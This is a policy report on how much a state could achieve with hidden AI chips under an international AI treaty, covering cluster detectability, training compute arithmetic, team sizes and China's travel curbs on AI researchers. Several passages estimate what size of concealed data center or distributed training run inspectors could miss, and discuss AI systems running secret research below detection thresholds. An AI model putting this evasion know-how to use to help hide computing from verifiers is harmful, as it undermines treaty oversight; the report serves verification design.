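# How far talent, data, experience and software limit what a state could do with hidden AI chips

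## What a secret AI program needs besides chips

Several research groups have drafted international agreements that would limit AI development, and most of the drafts depend on tracking computer chips. Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialized chips, which are costly, use a lot of electricity and come from a handful of factories. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, adds that chips are physical assets, so states can place verifiable controls on them more easily than on the other crucial inputs, data and algorithms.

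*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, and it proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would declare every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, admit inspectors to the sites and forbid training runs above a fixed size. They would also accept research restrictions, which would ban or monitor research likely to advance AI capabilities.

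Suppose a state joins such an agreement, declares most of its chips and hides the rest. Chips that are neither declared nor monitored are hidden compute, and AI development that the state conceals in breach of the agreement is a covert program. What the program could achieve depends on the number of chips and on whether the state can find researchers, training data, working software and people who have managed large training runs. Inspectors can tolerate some uncertainty about the chip count if a shortage of these other resources would cripple the program, but even a few thousand missing chips are a serious matter if the shortage would barely slow it down.

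### Units of computing

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and put runs above 10²² under supervision. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing power equal to that of one H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A newer chip may count as several H100-equivalents and an older one as a fraction of one. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, defines the unit by peak performance, and real training always runs slower than the peak. Epoch AI also applies the unit to whole sites. Its *Google Omaha*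 page, updated in September 2026, gives about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts for one large data center in Nebraska.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit), would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Ten thousand H100s would pass the higher limit in little more than a day.

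### From chips to a working model

A secret AI program needs people first, because they handle every other input. Researchers design the model, engineers make thousands of chips work as a single machine, and others collect data, write tests and repair hardware. Part of what they know is in papers and code. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and documents do not fully convey, such as how a training run looks a day before it fails or which published techniques stop working at large scale.

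According to the MIRI draft, their methods include the neural network's architecture, the optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the model), the selection and generation of data, and the strategies for splitting one run across many chips. Better methods yield more capability per FLOP, a ratio called algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. The transformer architecture, which nearly all current language models use, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2. Better methods can therefore substitute for chips, up to a point. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan said that Chinese AI companies, short of advanced chips because of American export controls, had turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions.

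A secret AI program needs software to run its methods on the chips. This includes routines that do the arithmetic on a particular type of chip, libraries that move data between chips, and tools that save a run's state so engineers can restart it. Much of this code is written for one manufacturer's chips and must be reworked for another's.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the first and largest, a model learns to predict text and other data, usually trillions of words of it. The resulting model knows a great deal but is poor at following instructions or finishing long tasks. Post-training makes it more useful. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to high scores. A set of such tasks with its scoring method is called a reinforcement learning environment.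 A simple example is a programming exercise with tests that the finished code must pass. These environments are also a kind of training data, but developers can't collect them by copying the web and have to build or buy them in large numbers.

One shortcut is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another and lets a weaker developer acquire some of a stronger developer's results without repeating the work. A program could also skip pre-training by starting with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Because of this possibility, the MIRI draft sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and no treaty can recall the ones whose weights they have released.

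Developers run experiments before the main training run because nobody can work out on paper which design will train well at full size. They try many variants on small models, extrapolate from the results and test their software on progressively larger groups of chips. This takes months, and in a covert program it would use hidden chips that the main run also needs. A team that skipped these experiments would risk the whole run on untested choices.

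### How the inputs combine

A simple product relates most of these inputs to one another:

*useful training = chips × peak speed × time × utilization × share of work not lost to failures × algorithmic efficiency*

The first three terms give the number of FLOP the hardware could perform in theory. Utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that a training run turns into useful work. It stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Scher and colleagues describe the 50% in their calculation as realistic but optimistic.

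Hardware failures also reduce the useful computing a program gets from its chips. When a component breaks, the run usually stops and restarts from the last saved copy, losing everything computed since then. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, cite the public record of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which trained on 16,384 H100s. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Interruptions waste a great deal of computing time unless engineers save often and restart quickly. Technicians fix some faults by hand, for example by reseating connectors or cleaning dust from optical fibers.

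Algorithmic efficiency, the last term, converts FLOP into capability. It has no natural unit, so analysts measure it against the methods in use at a chosen reference date.

Since the terms multiply, a program that reaches half the utilization of its rivals is in the same position as one with half the chips. Moderate weaknesses in several terms compound into a large one. The product lets a treaty verifier compare a shortage of skill with a shortage of hardware on a common scale, but it is a simplification because the terms affect each other. A larger cluster breaks down more often and is harder to keep busy, and a longer program gives an inexperienced team time to learn.

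Data and a minimum team act more like thresholds than like factors in the product. Once a developer has enough suitable text for the planned run, doubling it adds little, but more chips cannot make up for having almost none. A large run also needs somebody who can do each of the indispensable jobs. If nobody on the team can work out why the network keeps stalling or why the model has stopped learning, the run will probably produce no usable model at all, rather than one that is 10% worse. Once the team has covered every such job, additional good people still help, but their help already appears in the product as higher utilization, fewer losses and better methods. The thresholds are blurred, since developers can reuse data with diminishing returns and a thinly staffed team may still succeed, only more slowly.

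### How large a cluster could stay hidden

Estimates of the first term, the number of chips, start from what inspectors and intelligence agencies could detect. Scher and colleagues think that data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find, because their buildings, power lines and waste heat reveal them. They describe finding those with 10,000 as "likely also relatively easy". They say it is unclear how easy it would be to find those with 1,000, and they expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

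Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reach a similar result for unconcealed sites. Satellites can usually detect a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. Smaller sites are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively conceals its site would find 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to hide, but they conclude that verifiers cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000.

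Estimates for clusters of 10,000 chips differ partly because they assume different situations. Scher and colleagues assume that domestic authorities help the search with sales records, compulsory reporting and police powers, but they acknowledge that a government could sabotage the search on its own territory. A covert program is such a case, so the more pessimistic range is the better guide to it. That range is uncertain, though. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of satellite images, in which a classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed the four below. They also say that there is little research on active concealment and that intelligence agencies may have abilities unknown to the public. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds inspections, suppliers' records and open sources to the methods of detection,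 but cautions that inspectors would struggle against a well-hidden site with strong operational security.

Chip sales put a ceiling on how many chips a state could hide. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave on the order of a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, about a third of the country's computing power. These chips evaded American export rules, but they are not necessarily hidden compute in the treaty sense, because many may sit in ordinary commercial data centers that China would declare. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that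 a deliberate Chinese diversion would be of similar size, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any detection, according to a comment under its post *Additional research for Plan A*.

A training run can exceed the capacity of a state's largest site, because several sites can train one model together over a network. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. They favor tracking chips from the factory onward over searching for secret buildings. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that splitting a run this way loses almost no efficiency.

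Hiding a site can also lower the other terms of the product. Teague and colleagues examined a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed, which would need about 150 megawatts. They found power and cooling manageable, but the constant hands-on maintenance that a large run demands was the severe obstacle, and they judged the seabed an unlikely place for a covert program. Improving methods, however, make a covert program easier over time. If they keep improving threefold a year, the cluster that inspectors must be able to find shrinks at the same rate, and in two years a site of 1,000 H100-equivalents could do what takes 9,000 today.

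### Two kinds of cheater

Scher and colleagues name two threats to their agreement: countries that never join, and covert state-backed projects inside member states. Only a member state can run a covert program in the sense used above, but member states differ greatly in what they could contribute to one.

The United States and China host leading AI labs, so both have people on their territory who have trained frontier models, along with the code, cleaned data and reinforcement learning environments those people use. Both therefore already have more than the minimum talent, experience, data and software that a secret project needs. Either state would find it harder to move enough of these people and materials into the project without anyone noticing, because colleagues, competitors and foreign intelligence services know who the leading researchers are.

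A state that has chips but no such lab, perhaps because it built data centers to rent out to foreign companies, may be able to pay for everything on the list and still lack anyone who has done the work. It would have to recruit abroad, train its own people by trial and error, rely on open-weight models, or steal what it needs. Stolen model weights would give it a finished model to run but would not teach its engineers how to train the next one. Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, listed model weights, the algorithms or tacit knowledge for training, and chips as separate things that China may want to take.

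Many states lie between these positions, with a competent lab some way behind the leaders. A state's position can also change. If research restrictions held for ten years, a state with a formerly leading lab would have fewer people with recent experience of large training runs, and its head start over a state that had only chips would narrow.

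## Three views of what would hold a secret program back

Analysts disagree about which input a covert program would run short of, and each view leads to a different treaty. Some think it would be chips. Methods, unlike hardware, spread from lab to lab, so a program with a small fraction of the world's chips would need many years to build anything dangerous. Others think it would be people, because few can do the work and recruiting them might expose the program. A third view is that AI systems will soon do the research themselves, and a cheating state will then need computing power but very few people.

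### Chips as the limit

The most detailed case that chips would limit a secret program is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). It describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the reasoning is that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

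Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the arrangement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides audit. The search for existing chips relies on the size of large data centers and on sales records, and the project estimates that it would find 98.5% of them.

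The remaining chips could go to a covert program, but the project argues that such a program could not do much with them for a long time. Under Plan A developers must make their AI research public, so the program could read about a new method as soon as anyone else, but it would have no comparable source of chips. The governments in the scenario therefore let declared developers improve their models mainly by adding chips at audited sites, which widens their lead over the covert program, and hold back research into better algorithms, which would narrow that lead once published. In one episode of *AI 2040*, researchers think they may be close to models that learn on the job from small amounts of data, and one objection in the public argument that follows is that the breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

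The AI Futures Project's numbers come from a supplement on covert programs. A passage quoted in the discussion under the project's *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (2026) gives an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4% for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could divert. The estimate assumes that China begins a competent diversion effort a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It counts only what China could take without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median is the 1.5 million H100-equivalents mentioned earlier. Alexander's 1.5% of missing chips is just above the top of the range.

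In the branch of the scenario where China cheats, the covert program is smaller, with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million at that time. The median diversion would be 0.75% of that total. Amounts of this order are believable because Epoch AI found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025, though nobody had to hide those from treaty inspectors.

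Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects such a program to take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems speed up AI research and the resulting better systems speed it up further. Some readers found this hard to believe, because the scenario's pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive. The project replies that the program has far too few chips to repeat that year's work in a year. It estimates that ten times less computing power generally makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

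The project expects a covert program to have about 30 times less computing power than the leading labs had before the deal. If each further factor of ten slows research by the same ratio, a thirtyfold shortage would slow it about 14 times, so a year of work would take 14 years. The ends of the interval give 6 and 22 years. This calculation is cruder than the project's own model, but it shows where the decade comes from and how much it depends on one uncertain number. Most of the uncertainty, according to the project, is about how fast software is improving now.

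The decade also depends on slow progress in open research. If methods kept improving threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, and the covert program got all of the improvements, it would make up for a thirtyfold shortage of chips in a little over three years. By then it could do what the leading labs could do when the deal began. It would still be well short of superintelligence, but it would have lost much less time than one would expect from the chip count. The argument therefore depends as much on Plan A's limits on algorithmic research as on its control of chips, and the research limits are harder to enforce.

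The scenario gives a covert program a less than 10% chance of both staying hidden and moving fast enough to win, according to a passage a reader quotes in a comment on the AI Futures Project's post. The project thinks the agreement itself is much more likely to break down or badly degrade before 2040, at about 50%. The scenario concludes from the low chance of success that cheating would not be worthwhile for China. The reader disagrees because the agreement slows the United States whether or not the secret program succeeds, so China might sign, cheat and count the delay as a gain. This objection weakens the hope that poor prospects would deter a state from trying, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how fast the program would advance.

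On the chips view, a treaty should mainly verify where chips are, from the factory to the audited site. The view also puts a time limit on the agreement. Alexander argues that the signatories should get what they want from it within a decade or two, before enough hidden chips accumulate to be dangerous and before better chips and algorithms make dangerous training possible on a university's computers. The project says its team members had different intuitions about covert programs. Tom Davidson criticizes Plan A's growing stock of declared chips as "dry tinder" because, if the agreement collapsed, their owners could quickly turn all of them to the forbidden research. The project thinks a version that limits the chips themselves, and relies less on limiting algorithms, is worth working out and would probably be easier to enforce.

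### People and know-how as the limit

Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI draft, makes much of the case that people are the limit, but expects this to be true only for a time. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) describes the skills that advance the frontier as rare and estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have them. As long as humans drive the research, a covert program has to draw on this group, so a verifier has a limited number of people to watch.

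A new team would need experience as well as chips. Scher cites practitioners who report that many ideas work well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Experienced researchers have seen some of these failures and can avoid them, but a team without such researchers has to use scarce computing time to discover them. On this argument, the shortage of people makes the shortage of chips worse, and an estimate that starts from the chip count and assumes a leading lab's competence overstates what a secret program could do.

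Secrecy then takes away several of the usual remedies. The program can't advertise for staff or hire a well-known specialist without someone wondering where that person went. Its researchers can't ask at a conference whether anyone has seen a puzzling result before. If managers divide the work so that nobody knows the whole, an engineer tracing a fault may not be allowed to talk to the colleague who caused it. These restrictions don't make the work impossible, but they do the most harm to a small team with little experience.

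Every recruit could also reveal the program. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of giving it away. A team of 50 would then have a 78% chance of keeping the secret for five years, and a team of 500 only an 8% chance. Nobody knows the real rate, and loyalty or fear could make it much lower, but hiring more people to fill skill gaps would still make the program harder to keep secret. Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects.

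A ban would shrink the pool of researchers further. Scher informally estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level once an agreement made the work a crime, though the paper describes the figure as speculative and dependent on credible enforcement. The estimate applies least to researchers in a secret government program, because the government can promise its own citizens immunity, pay them well and tell them that they are serving their country. The general decline would still hurt the program indirectly, because fewer people elsewhere would be inventing methods for it to copy.

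The evidence that people would expose a program is mixed. Scher notes that data centers and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research seems harder to detect than past secret weapons programs. A few hundred people at desks look like any other software office. The argument that people would expose a program is also much weaker for the United States and China, which could move part of an existing lab into secrecy, where its members would keep working with colleagues they know.

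If skilled people are the limit, a treaty can allow a larger error in the chip count, as long as verifiers keep track of the people who know how to use the chips. The treaty should protect and reward informants, and give researchers who lose their jobs because of it a reason to turn down secret work. A long ban helps verifiers because fewer people will have recent experience. Openness becomes a drawback, since Plan A's rule that everyone must publish would teach outsiders some of what they lack. Scher instead lists keeping algorithms and training data from spreading among the measures an agreement could use.

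### AI systems as the workforce

The first two views assume that people do the research, or at least direct it. Scher expects this to stop being true. AI companies are already trying to automate the work of their engineers and researchers, and Scher writes that AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement comes into force. Until models become good enough, a program needs both human experts and chips, but "after that point, only compute is needed."

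A human expert takes years to train, can do only one job at a time, and may refuse the work or inform on the employer. An operator can copy a capable model onto as many chips as are available and doesn't need to recruit the copies. Scher adds that AI systems are considerably harder to detect than human researchers, especially small models that run on consumer hardware. A secret data center would then use some of its chips to run models that work through research ideas and write code, and others to run the experiments that test those ideas.

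Scher cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents. That is half the size of the smallest cluster that members would have to declare under the MIRI draft. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size. An AI workforce with a few such machines could, in principle, do a good deal of research below the level at which inspectors start to look.

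"Only compute is needed" leaves out the model that would do the research. Scher says elsewhere in the paper that, under most plausible rules, automating forbidden work would take both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable AI. A state could train such a model before it signs, download one if a developer has released it, or steal one. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing one. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the signatories resume scaling up only once they trust their protections against theft. The project also wants better limits on what a covert program could gain by distillation, and it expects monitoring of the legally deployed models to make them very hard to use for secret research.

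Access to a good model would not remove the need for large experiments either. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most important innovations help by different amounts in small and large training runs. Even a thousand AI systems doing research would have to wait to test their ideas if they had too few chips. Scher reports that earlier studies of automated research disagree about how much this would slow them, and that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research today.

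Here the argument comes close to the AI Futures Project's. The project's estimate of more than a decade is already for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research, and the program is slow because it has too few chips to run and test them. Both sides therefore agree that computing power is the resource that stays scarce after automation, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. The project thinks the shortage would hold a covert program back for long enough to be useful, if the signatories also restrain algorithmic progress. Scher calls undetected data centers the most difficult challenge for restrictions on research, especially if models become good at AI research before an agreement exists.

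That makes the starting date part of the design. The AI Futures Project's agreement would begin about a year before AI can take over the work of programmers, and the group says that covert programs would be much more worrying if it started later. Scher would first try to prevent the development of models that could automate the forbidden research, and then try to stop them from spreading. If both fail, inspectors have to find much smaller clusters and check what the models on declared chips are working on. Watching AI systems at least raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people.

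### Where the views part

Much of the dispute depends on how many people a covert program needs, which in turn depends on its goal. Scher's estimate of thousands or tens of thousands counts the people relevant to frontier development. A program meant only to reproduce last year's model from published methods needs a much smaller group, perhaps one small enough to keep a secret. For a state that already has a lab, the risk of exposure would be a much weaker constraint if the work took dozens of people than if it took many hundreds of specialists.

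Experience is separate from team size, since a large team may include nobody who has managed a large training run. If inexperience wasted half of a program's useful computing, the loss would be real but small beside the thirtyfold shortage of chips in the AI Futures Project's estimates. Inexperience matters far more if a new team's first runs fail, or if the team spends years learning what to do. The people view is right only if inexperience does something closer to this greater damage, at least in states without a leading lab.

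How well a secret program keeps up also depends on whether methods leak. The AI Futures Project assumes that most do, except for large libraries of reinforcement learning environments, software and hardware designed for each other, and algorithms that work only at large scale. These exceptions matter because, if they account for most of the recent progress, a covert program will fall steadily behind even when it can read every paper. If the important ideas are instead short and simple, they are more likely to leak, since Scher warns that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge and hard to secure.

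Software and data fall somewhere between methods and chips. A thief can quickly copy code or a collection of training tasks, but the code may not suit the program's chips, and the tasks go out of date as models learn to solve them. A program that can't steal or buy replacements has to make them, which takes skilled labor. People who think know-how is the limit see this as more work for a small staff. Those who expect automation reply that writing code and building training tasks will be among the first jobs AI systems take over.

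How far AI replaces researchers affects all the other answers, and partial replacement may matter almost as much as full replacement. If models did nine-tenths of the work, a program that once needed 500 specialists might need only 50, and in the illustration above its chance of staying secret for five years would rise from 8% to 78%. Those 50 would have to be the specialists whose work the models could not yet do.

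## How many skilled people a frontier model takes

Counts of the people who could build advanced AI range from about a hundred to tens of millions, because they cover different groups. Scher and colleagues give three figures that bear on a covert program. The top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

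Scher and colleagues reached the figure of 5,000 by adding up lists of contributors and rounding the total up generously. OpenAI named 470 people for GPT-5, Google 1,135 for Gemini 1.5, Meta 559 for Llama 3, DeepSeek 199 for V3, Alibaba 177 for Qwen3 and Moonshot AI 168 for Kimi K2, which makes 2,708. Almost half of the estimate is therefore an allowance for people not on these lists, because Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count and other companies may also have suitable staff. The companies also follow no common rule about whom to list. Google's list is nearly seven times as long as Moonshot's, which may be due as much to generous crediting as to extra work on the model.

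The estimate of the critical group's size rests on one remark by David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence. He said in a 2025 interview that fewer than 150 people were worth trusting "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. This is a manager's guess about how many people could lead such a project. One project would need only a few of these leaders, each normally with a staff. The guess may leave out people in Chinese labs whom an American executive has never worked with.

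Scher and colleagues don't explain the 70,000, and many conference-goers are students or academics who have never trained a large model. Their broadest estimates are even rougher, with about a million people working at the main chip companies and anywhere from several million to tens of millions having basic technical knowledge of AI. The latter range is based partly on the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A state could train some of these people, given time. For a program starting soon, the 5,000 is a better guide to the hiring pool, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

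### Small teams near the frontier

The three Chinese lists are the shortest of the six, and two of them belong to young companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek's staff have been studied the most. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (Hoover Institution, 2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart found 356 authors on the company's seven main papers, the latest of them from April 2026, up from the 223 they had found on the first five a year earlier. Only 31 people are listed on all seven. The total still counts anyone who has left, so it doesn't show how many researchers DeepSeek has at any one time.

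Some South Korean developers have built models with fewer people. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 43 people behind a language model partly funded by the South Korean government. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) names 39 core contributors and 13 others for a model from the startup Upstage. Neither developer is among the top companies that Scher and colleagues counted, so these lists are better evidence of how many people a follower needs than of how many a leader needs.

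At the one-in-a-thousand yearly leak rate from the earlier illustration, a team the size of Kimi K2's would have a 43% chance of staying secret for five years, and a team the size of A.X K2's would have an 81% chance. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a big project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few people pursuing a different approach to AI on ordinary hardware.

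### Who does what

Baek and colleagues list 43 people by job: 18 worked on model engineering, 20 on data engineering, two on computing infrastructure and three on business and compliance. Their report has no separate groups for pre-training, reinforcement learning or evaluation, and on a team this small the same engineers probably moved between these tasks.

Another recent contributor list shows how much labor goes into data. *K2-Horizon* (Han, Jia and colleagues, 2026) credits 11 people for pre-training data, 17 for mid-training data (mid-training is an intermediate stage that uses smaller amounts of carefully chosen material) and 30 for post-training data. These 58 credits belong to only 35 people, seven of whom worked on all three stages, so adding up the roles on a team overestimates its size.

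*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used standard post-training algorithms and put almost all its post-training effort into building tasks and reinforcement learning environments, which accounted for essentially all of the improvement at that stage. DeepSeek's engineers judge that better data and environments now bring a much higher return than new post-training algorithms. If they are right, post-training depends less on inventive researchers and more on careful software engineers, who are far more numerous. DeepSeek also used subject experts from outside AI to help define what counts as good pre-training data.

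Nobody seems to have measured which of these skills is scarcest. Headcounts are a poor guide, because a job may occupy two people either because it needs only two or because the company could find no more. Still, the computing infrastructure group looks like the most fragile part of a small team. Losing one of A.X K2's two infrastructure specialists would halve that group, while losing one data engineer would shrink the data group by 5%. A covert program might need more than two specialists, because it couldn't freely ask a chip maker or cloud company for help. Luan's remark suggests a second shortage, of people with good enough judgment to commit a huge computing budget to one design. Data and evaluation jobs should be easier to fill, since many of the workers could come from ordinary software companies.

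### Where the researchers trained and where they work

Most of DeepSeek's staff learned their skills in China. Johnston and Zegart could trace the affiliations of 271 DeepSeek authors, and 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. A country with strong universities and companies can evidently staff a leading lab without sending most of the lab's staff abroad.

Foreign experience may be more common at the center of DeepSeek than in the rest of the company, since only ten of the 31 people who signed every paper have purely Chinese careers on record. The 80 authors who have held an American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China. But citations are a rough measure of ability, especially the ability to run a large cluster. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year,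 partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own recent papers.

Most Chinese AI researchers established in the United States have stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, started from 675 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a major AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The sample is small and leaves out anyone who entered the field after 2019.

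A low rate of return also does little to stop know-how from spreading, because one person can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in China in 2023.

Sheehan and Zhuang report that Chinese institutions employed 11% of the sampled NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. Over the same period, the share of authors with first degrees from China rose from 29% to nearly half. All other countries combined employed the remaining 30% in both years. These figures are four years old and cover only academic publishing, but they suggest that a state other than the US or China would have a small domestic pool of skilled people.

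### How China keeps its researchers and companies

The Chinese government has begun to control where leading AI staff may travel and who may buy the companies they build. In April 2026 it told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore. It also stopped the company's co-founders from leaving China, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026).

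Travel limits at other private firms came to light the next month. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reports that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to go abroad if the government considers them strategically important. Companies have also asked senior researchers to hand in their passports, a practice that started at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. China had long placed such limits on academics and managers of state-owned companies, but Nusca notes that extending them to private AI firms is new.

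By late September, China's travel approval rule covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips, and officials planned to extend it to more people. This comes from InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

A formal regulation on leaving and entering the country took effect on September 15. It allows ministries to stop citizens from leaving China if they have broken rules on exports or technology transfer in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The lawyers Song and Guan point out that this requires an actual violation and that officials may not hold someone back merely because of an occupation or employer. But the approvals for AI staff depend on people's jobs and began months before the regulation took effect, so they probably rest on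 other powers or informal pressure. Outside analysts expect officials to apply the regulation broadly. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore remarked that authorities can define security offenses vaguely and adjust them easily.

In October the government also proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews explained in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) that foreigners could keep using Chinese models online, but that Beijing wants more control over transfers of the underlying technology.

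These measures would make a Chinese covert program easier to staff and harder to spot. The government already knows who its key people are, it can keep them at home, and a researcher whose family can't travel has more to lose by informing. A researcher's absence from foreign conferences would no longer be much of a clue, since they may have lacked permission to go. Other states would find it harder to hire an experienced Chinese team or buy a company that has one. The policy could also drive some researchers abroad. InternetUA relays Bloomberg's suggestion that ambitious researchers may feel they have to choose early in their careers whether to leave, and some would presumably go before they were important enough to be on a list.

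### Whether a few hundred people are enough

The figure of 168 contributors to Kimi K2 is better read as the size of an excellent team than as the number of competent programmers any state would need, so a shortage of skilled labor could still hold back a large state. A contributor list leaves out how many candidates the company could choose from, and DeepSeek and Moonshot recruited in a country that educates nearly half of the field's leading authors. Teams of the same size that failed also rarely publish a list.

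Small teams also borrow a great deal from outside. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with Muon, an optimizer that researchers elsewhere published in 2024 and others then adapted to large models. It found images and web pages through Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, and built coding tasks from public software projects and the work sessions of outside partners. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites work from American companies, universities and Chinese competitors. Eleven of the 13 additional contributors to Upstage's model work at universities, including Stanford and New York University.

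A secret team could still use published methods and free software, but it couldn't invite foreign professors to contribute or let outside companies try a model and report its mistakes.

Contributor lists leave people out too. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) thanks seven teams within the electronics company Xiaomi that helped with its model, along with others "not explicitly listed in this paper". Such lists seldom include the contractors who write training tasks, the suppliers' engineers who fix faulty hardware or the technicians who replace cables. If every credited researcher relied on two such people, a project with 170 names would involve about 510. Most of the extra people wouldn't need to know what the project was for, so the risk of exposure would rise by less than the headcount.

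Contributor lists can also overcount the skilled people a model takes. Long lists include people who helped for a few weeks, and three of A.X K2's 43 contributors handled business and compliance. A reasonable estimate is that 50 to 200 skilled people could follow some distance behind the frontier using published methods, and that keeping pace with it would take a few hundred. Both estimates exclude support staff and assume that the team includes experienced people.

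Finding this many people would be a modest obstacle for the United States or China. A team of 150 would be 3% of the 5,000 people at top companies worldwide. Taking them all from one lab would be conspicuous, though, since 150 is more than 40% of everyone who has co-written one of DeepSeek's main papers. A government could instead draw a few people from each of several labs, or take over a whole lab and give it a harmless public task.

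The United States would have a harder time than China staffing a secret project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that nearly half of top-tier researchers come from China, and that a secret American project might not be able to complete the background checks many of them would need for security clearances. Among the NeurIPS authors who worked at American institutions in 2019, 27% had first degrees from China. American engineers can also refuse to join. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a startup if the alternative was living in rural North Dakota. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of how to protect AI models, replied that only small groups with direct access to the most sensitive material would need to work in such isolation.

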